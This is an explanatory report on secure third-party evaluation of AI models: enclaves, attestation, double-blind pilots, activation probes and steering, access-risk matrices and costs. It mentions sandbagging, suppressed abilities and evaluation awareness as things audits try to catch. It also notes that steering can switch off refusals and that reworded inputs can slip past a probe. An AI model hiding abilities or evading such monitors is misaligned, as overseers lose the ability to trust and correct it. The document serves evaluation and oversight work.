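Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether the model behind the bank's agent recognises that a recipient is an outsider before it emails a customer's record. A research interface could handle the test like this:

1. The evaluator submits 1,000 test conversations, half with outside recipients, and asks to train a probe on the activations at one layer, just before the agent calls the email tool.
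2. The interface checks that the request uses only permitted operations and stays within the evaluator's quota.
3. The provider's servers run the conversations through the protected model and copy the activations into a closed workspace. The evaluator's code trains the probe there on 800 conversations and tries it on the other 200.
4. A filter inspects what the code wants to send out. It releases the 200 scores and blocks the activations.
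5. Both sides keep a record of the request, the model version, the code and everything that left.

The probe multiplies each internal value by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of learned weights and *b* is a constant. If the probe is correct on 190 of the 200 conversations, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. Zhong and colleagues suspected that many white-box tools merely detect which facts appear in the input.

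The evaluator can test this with a second operation, called steering, which changes the activations while the model is working:

*h*′ = *h* − α*v*

where *v* is the direction that stands for "outsider" and α sets the strength of the change. Suppose the agent emails outsiders in 2% of conversations normally and in 9% with that direction removed. The model's recognition of outsiders was probably helping to hold it back. The evaluator should also subtract a random direction of the same length, because any disturbance might make the agent careless.

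Apollo Research (2026) wants to use steering in its tests of evaluation awareness, but few outside evaluators can steer a leading model. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* described outsiders' access to model internals as "highly limited" and dependent on the developer's discretion.

### What an enclave can prove

In this example, the evaluator has to trust the provider to run the right model and not to read the test questions. A secure enclave reduces the need for that trust. Computers encrypt data on disk and in transit, but to work on the data they traditionally had to decrypt it in memory, where the machine's operator could read it. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that with confidential computing, the processor keeps the memory encrypted and isolated, and the operator never gets the keys.

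The enclave can also attest to what software it is running. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to create a private signing key. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate that lets anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. When the enclave starts, each layer of software takes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the next layer before handing over control. The chip signs the full set of hashes.

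Before sending any questions, the evaluator checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software it has agreed to. It also supplies a fresh random number that the signed report must include, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. Unless independent programmers can rebuild the software from public source code and get the same hashes, the evaluator knows only that some fixed program is running, not which one.

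This would help against the dishonest developer in Goyal and colleagues' experiment, who answered an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Approved software in an enclave would not make that substitution, and changing the software would change its hash. The protection fails if the chip's secrets leak, the approved software has a serious flaw, or the cloud host and the chip manufacturer collude. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also says that it is unclear how well current hardware would resist a determined attacker, and that new chips might be necessary.

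### Trials with Anthropic and Google

In 2024, the non-profit OpenMined ran a trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI, now the AI Security Institute). Each side could approve or refuse every computation, and the evaluation itself took under two hours, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). The trial showed that a company and a government body could share control of an evaluation, but neither had a secret at stake. The model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the test was five rows of a public set of biology questions.

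*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced Google's pilot on 27 August. The pilot tested a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with private prompts. AVERI, the auditing institute, used prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards from a reserve that the benchmark organisation MLCommons had never shown to any model. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the replies.

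OpenMined's PySyft software managed the exchange. Each side uploads its private material and code to the enclave, reviews the other's code, and approves the run. Whoever hosts the enclave can switch it off but has no other special power. Either side may want to hide part of its code, and the hidden part could copy out the other side's secrets. A companion program therefore checks that hidden code calls only approved functions, none of which can send data over a network.

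In practice, the evaluators had to trust Google more than this design intends. Rewriting the model's software to use only open components would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI agreed to a set-up in which it couldn't inspect all of the code. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get identical hashes. Google's services signed and verified the attestation report, and Google owned the model and ran the cloud. Nothing suggests that Google looked at the questions, but an independent host and verifier would have given the evaluators stronger proof that it hadn't.

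The pilot also gave them no view of the model's internals, so it was still black-box testing, though with better secrecy. That secrecy is valuable. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence that benchmark data had leaked into the training of about half of 31 models. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that it is hard to trust an evaluation's independence or results if the evaluator has no privacy from the provider.

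### A design for looking inside

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), proposes combining enclaves with the kind of internal test described above. The aim is to find faults that black-box testing can't reliably detect, such as suppressed abilities, hidden mechanisms, and dangerous knowledge that a developer has tried and failed to remove.

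The design adds a standard "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" to the enclave that would give evaluators analytical signals from inside the model but not the raw parameters. It also adds a "governed egress pipeline" that would control outgoing data to limit how much of the model anyone could extract. The paper offers three ways to deploy the system that spread trust differently among the parties, in the hope that more providers will accept at least one.

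The paper's evidence is a formal threat model and an analysis of the remaining risks. It describes the confidential hardware as ready for production use, but the instrumentation layer as still needing to be built and tested. It proposes a small pilot facility.

Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has tried part of a very similar design. Its researcher Alejandro Tlaie had worked on remote access with Farrell in 2025, when both considered on-site evaluations preferable but not yet feasible. Companies have since begun to host evaluators on site, but remote access could still serve those who can't send staff to an office for weeks.

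*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes the trial. Pour Demain's design lets an evaluator copy activations, steer the model, calculate gradients for its inputs, and see which of its specialised sub-networks handle each token. In the trial, the think tank ran a tool for copying activations on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, across eight graphics chips in protected mode. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclaves. Their paper covers feasibility and speed and reports no findings about the model. GLM-5.1's weights are public, so no provider had to decide whether to trust the system with secret weights.

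### RUSI's matrix of access and risk

Providers also need to know which kinds of access require the most protection. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) tried to answer this in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted 39 experts in all, including staff of AI developers. Google supported the project.

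The resulting matrix rates how much each type of access contributes to each type of security risk. A high rating means an attack would be much harder without that access, a medium rating means the access meaningfully helps, and a low rating means it contributes little.

| Type of access | Risks with a high rating |
|---|---|
| Sending queries and reading outputs | Getting round safeguards |
| Reading the model's internals | Theft of the model; accidental exposure |
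| Changing the internals, including by fine-tuning | Tampering with the model; getting round safeguards; use as a weapon; access that continues after permission ends |
| Configuration, such as system prompts | None |
| Training data | Reconstruction of the model's abilities; accidental exposure |
| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure |
| Tools and connections around the model | Access that continues after permission ends |
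| Computing infrastructure | Stolen credentials; access that continues after permission ends |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that permission to change a model's internals is the riskiest kind of access. They consider queries and evaluation data the least risky overall, although their matrix gives configuration access no high ratings.

The ratings are expert judgements, which the report calls indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical. Few of the incidents it cites involved evaluators. In the closest case, from February 2023, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers without restricting access to the underlying files, and the full weights appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. That is a good reason to keep weights on protected servers, but it provides little evidence about the danger of letting someone run a probe there.

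To guard against theft, the report recommends enclaves, export-blocking environments, session logs and security screening of staff. It suggests hardware security keys to protect against stolen credentials, and passwords and accounts that expire automatically so that access ends on time. Contracts would cover data destruction, breach reporting and protection for good-faith research. The list of safeguards has no entry for tampering with the model, even though tampering is one of the main reasons the report rates write access so high.

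Much of that risk would go away if the evaluator fine-tuned a copy in an isolated environment and the provider deleted it afterwards, because the changes would never reach a customer. The report does recommend isolated fine-tuning, as a defence against people getting round safeguards. But a provider that read only the ratings might refuse fine-tuning first, even though it exposed sandbagging better than any other method in Taylor and colleagues' auditing game.

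### Secrets in small outputs

Even a harmless-looking result carries some information about the model. A layer with 8,192 internal values of two bytes each produces about 16 kilobytes of activations per token. A thousand conversations of 2,000 tokens would produce 33 gigabytes, which could be valuable to a competitor. The probe's 200 scores, by contrast, fit in less than one kilobyte.

A limit on outgoing data therefore protects the weights well. A model with a trillion parameters of one byte each takes up a terabyte. At one megabyte a day, an evaluator who could get weights past the filter would need more than 2,700 years to copy them all out.

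McCann-Sayles and Verma point out that even the size of a model's weights can be highly sensitive. A model's width is a single number, which Carlini and colleagues worked out through an ordinary API. Anyone who receives one full list of activations can find it by counting the entries. The interface could avoid revealing the width by returning only scores or by compressing every list to a standard length. A determined evaluator might still infer something from many results, so providers would also need confidentiality agreements.

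If the provider's staff read each result before releasing it, they could also use the filter to withhold an embarrassing one by calling it a trade secret. It would be safer for both sides to agree beforehand on the permitted size and format of results, let software enforce those rules, and keep a record of everything it blocks.

### Questions outside the menu

Evaluators can run only the operations that an interface supports, and a missing operation may be the one that would have revealed a fault. *vLLM-Lens*, the tool that Pour Demain used, offers a fairly small subset of the available techniques and works only with the main stream of values that passes from layer to layer. Its developers say that coding agents can add more operations fairly easily. But in an enclave, any addition changes the software's hash, and both sides would have to review the software again. If each review took a week,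 an evaluator with 20 business days could try at most three new ideas.

PySyft's approach is more flexible because evaluators can write their own programs from approved functions. If those functions include basic arithmetic on activations, evaluators can run a huge number of analyses, including ones nobody planned. The approach doesn't help with material outside the model, such as staff messages or a list of known bugs.

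*Auditor in a box* suggests putting an open-source language model inside an enclave as the auditor. It could read a laboratory's private records and report only the answer to an agreed question. One proposed use is recurring checks on a laboratory's internal practices. The model could follow up something odd in a transcript without showing the transcript to anyone. But the people relying on its answer couldn't check it against the records. METR's investigators also found that the AI agents they used to analyse the Hugging Face incident were often unreliable. An evaluator working on site can at least ask an engineer what a strange log entry means.

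### The provider at the controls

Attestation can show which weights and software ran in a test, but not whether customers get the same ones. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running benchmarks in enclaves and publishing the signed results in a public registry, where users could verify that the model they are using passed. The paper presents a prototype built on AWS.

For the bank, this would be a far stronger check than comparing saved replies from month to month. The provider would also have to serve customers from attested hardware and include the filters and system prompt in what the hardware measures. Otherwise, the provider could pass the audit with a strict filter and loosen that filter the next day.

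Even with an enclave, the provider decides whether to take part and which operations an evaluator may run. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports solid academic agreement that secure infrastructure can make deeper access possible, but also a gap between the infrastructure that could exist and what is in place. Rules such as the EU's Code of Practice may do more to close that gap than better chips.

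### What protection costs

Protected hardware slows ordinary use only a little, typically by 5% to 7% according to McCann-Sayles and Verma. The slowdown is larger when a tool looks inside the model. Normally the main processor records the sequence of instructions for producing a token, and the graphics chips replay it. A tool that copies activations has to interrupt after each layer, so the recording must be turned off. Each instruction then travels separately to the graphics chips, over a link that protected mode encrypts. The timings below come from a model other than GLM-5.1.

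| Set-up | Unprotected | Protected | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard software | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11% |
| Recording turned off | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33% |
| Recording turned off, with the activation tool | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38% |

On GLM-5.1, protection added 6.7% with the standard software and 33.4% with the activation tool.

The percentages understate the total slowdown an evaluator would face. Going from standard software on unprotected hardware to the activation tool on protected hardware increases the time almost fivefold, from 0.445 to 2.168 seconds. Most of that increase comes from turning off the recording, which would slow down an evaluator using this tool on any hardware. If prices rose in proportion, the 30,000 conversations that cost the bank $2,100 at GPT-6 Astra's rates would cost about $10,000, which is affordable for a serious audit. McCann-Sayles and Verma think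 a better design could use the slow mode only for the layers under study, but nobody has built it yet.

Model size is a bigger technical obstacle. Google's pilot used one graphics chip and Pour Demain's trial used eight, while the largest models run across many machines. Trask and colleagues describe extending their method to large clusters as the next step. Even so, they found that the time people spend on legal agreements and code review had replaced computing as the main bottleneck. A standard contract and a standard set of approved functions might therefore save more time than faster encryption would.

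### What a bank could use

Some of this could become available to ordinary deployers fairly soon. Cohere already explains confidential computing in its customer documentation, and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out principles for a service that protects users' inputs and outputs. The bank could use such a service to test its agent on real customers' requests without letting the cloud host read them. If the service also attested to which model and filters produced each reply, the bank would know when they had changed and it needed to repeat its tests.

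A provider could also run a standard probe itself and return one score with each reply, such as the probability that the model represents the recipient of an email as an outsider. The bank could hold high-scoring emails until someone had checked them. The provider would need to limit repeated queries, because a con artist with an account could keep rewording a message until the score fell.

Providers will probably keep limiting steering, gradients and fine-tuning with a custom objective to a few vetted evaluators. Gradients make it easier to calculate attacks on a model, and steering might switch off its refusals. Each project also takes legal work and code review that a provider could not repeat for thousands of customers. The bank could still benefit if one of those evaluators tested the model the bank uses and published the result with the model's hash.
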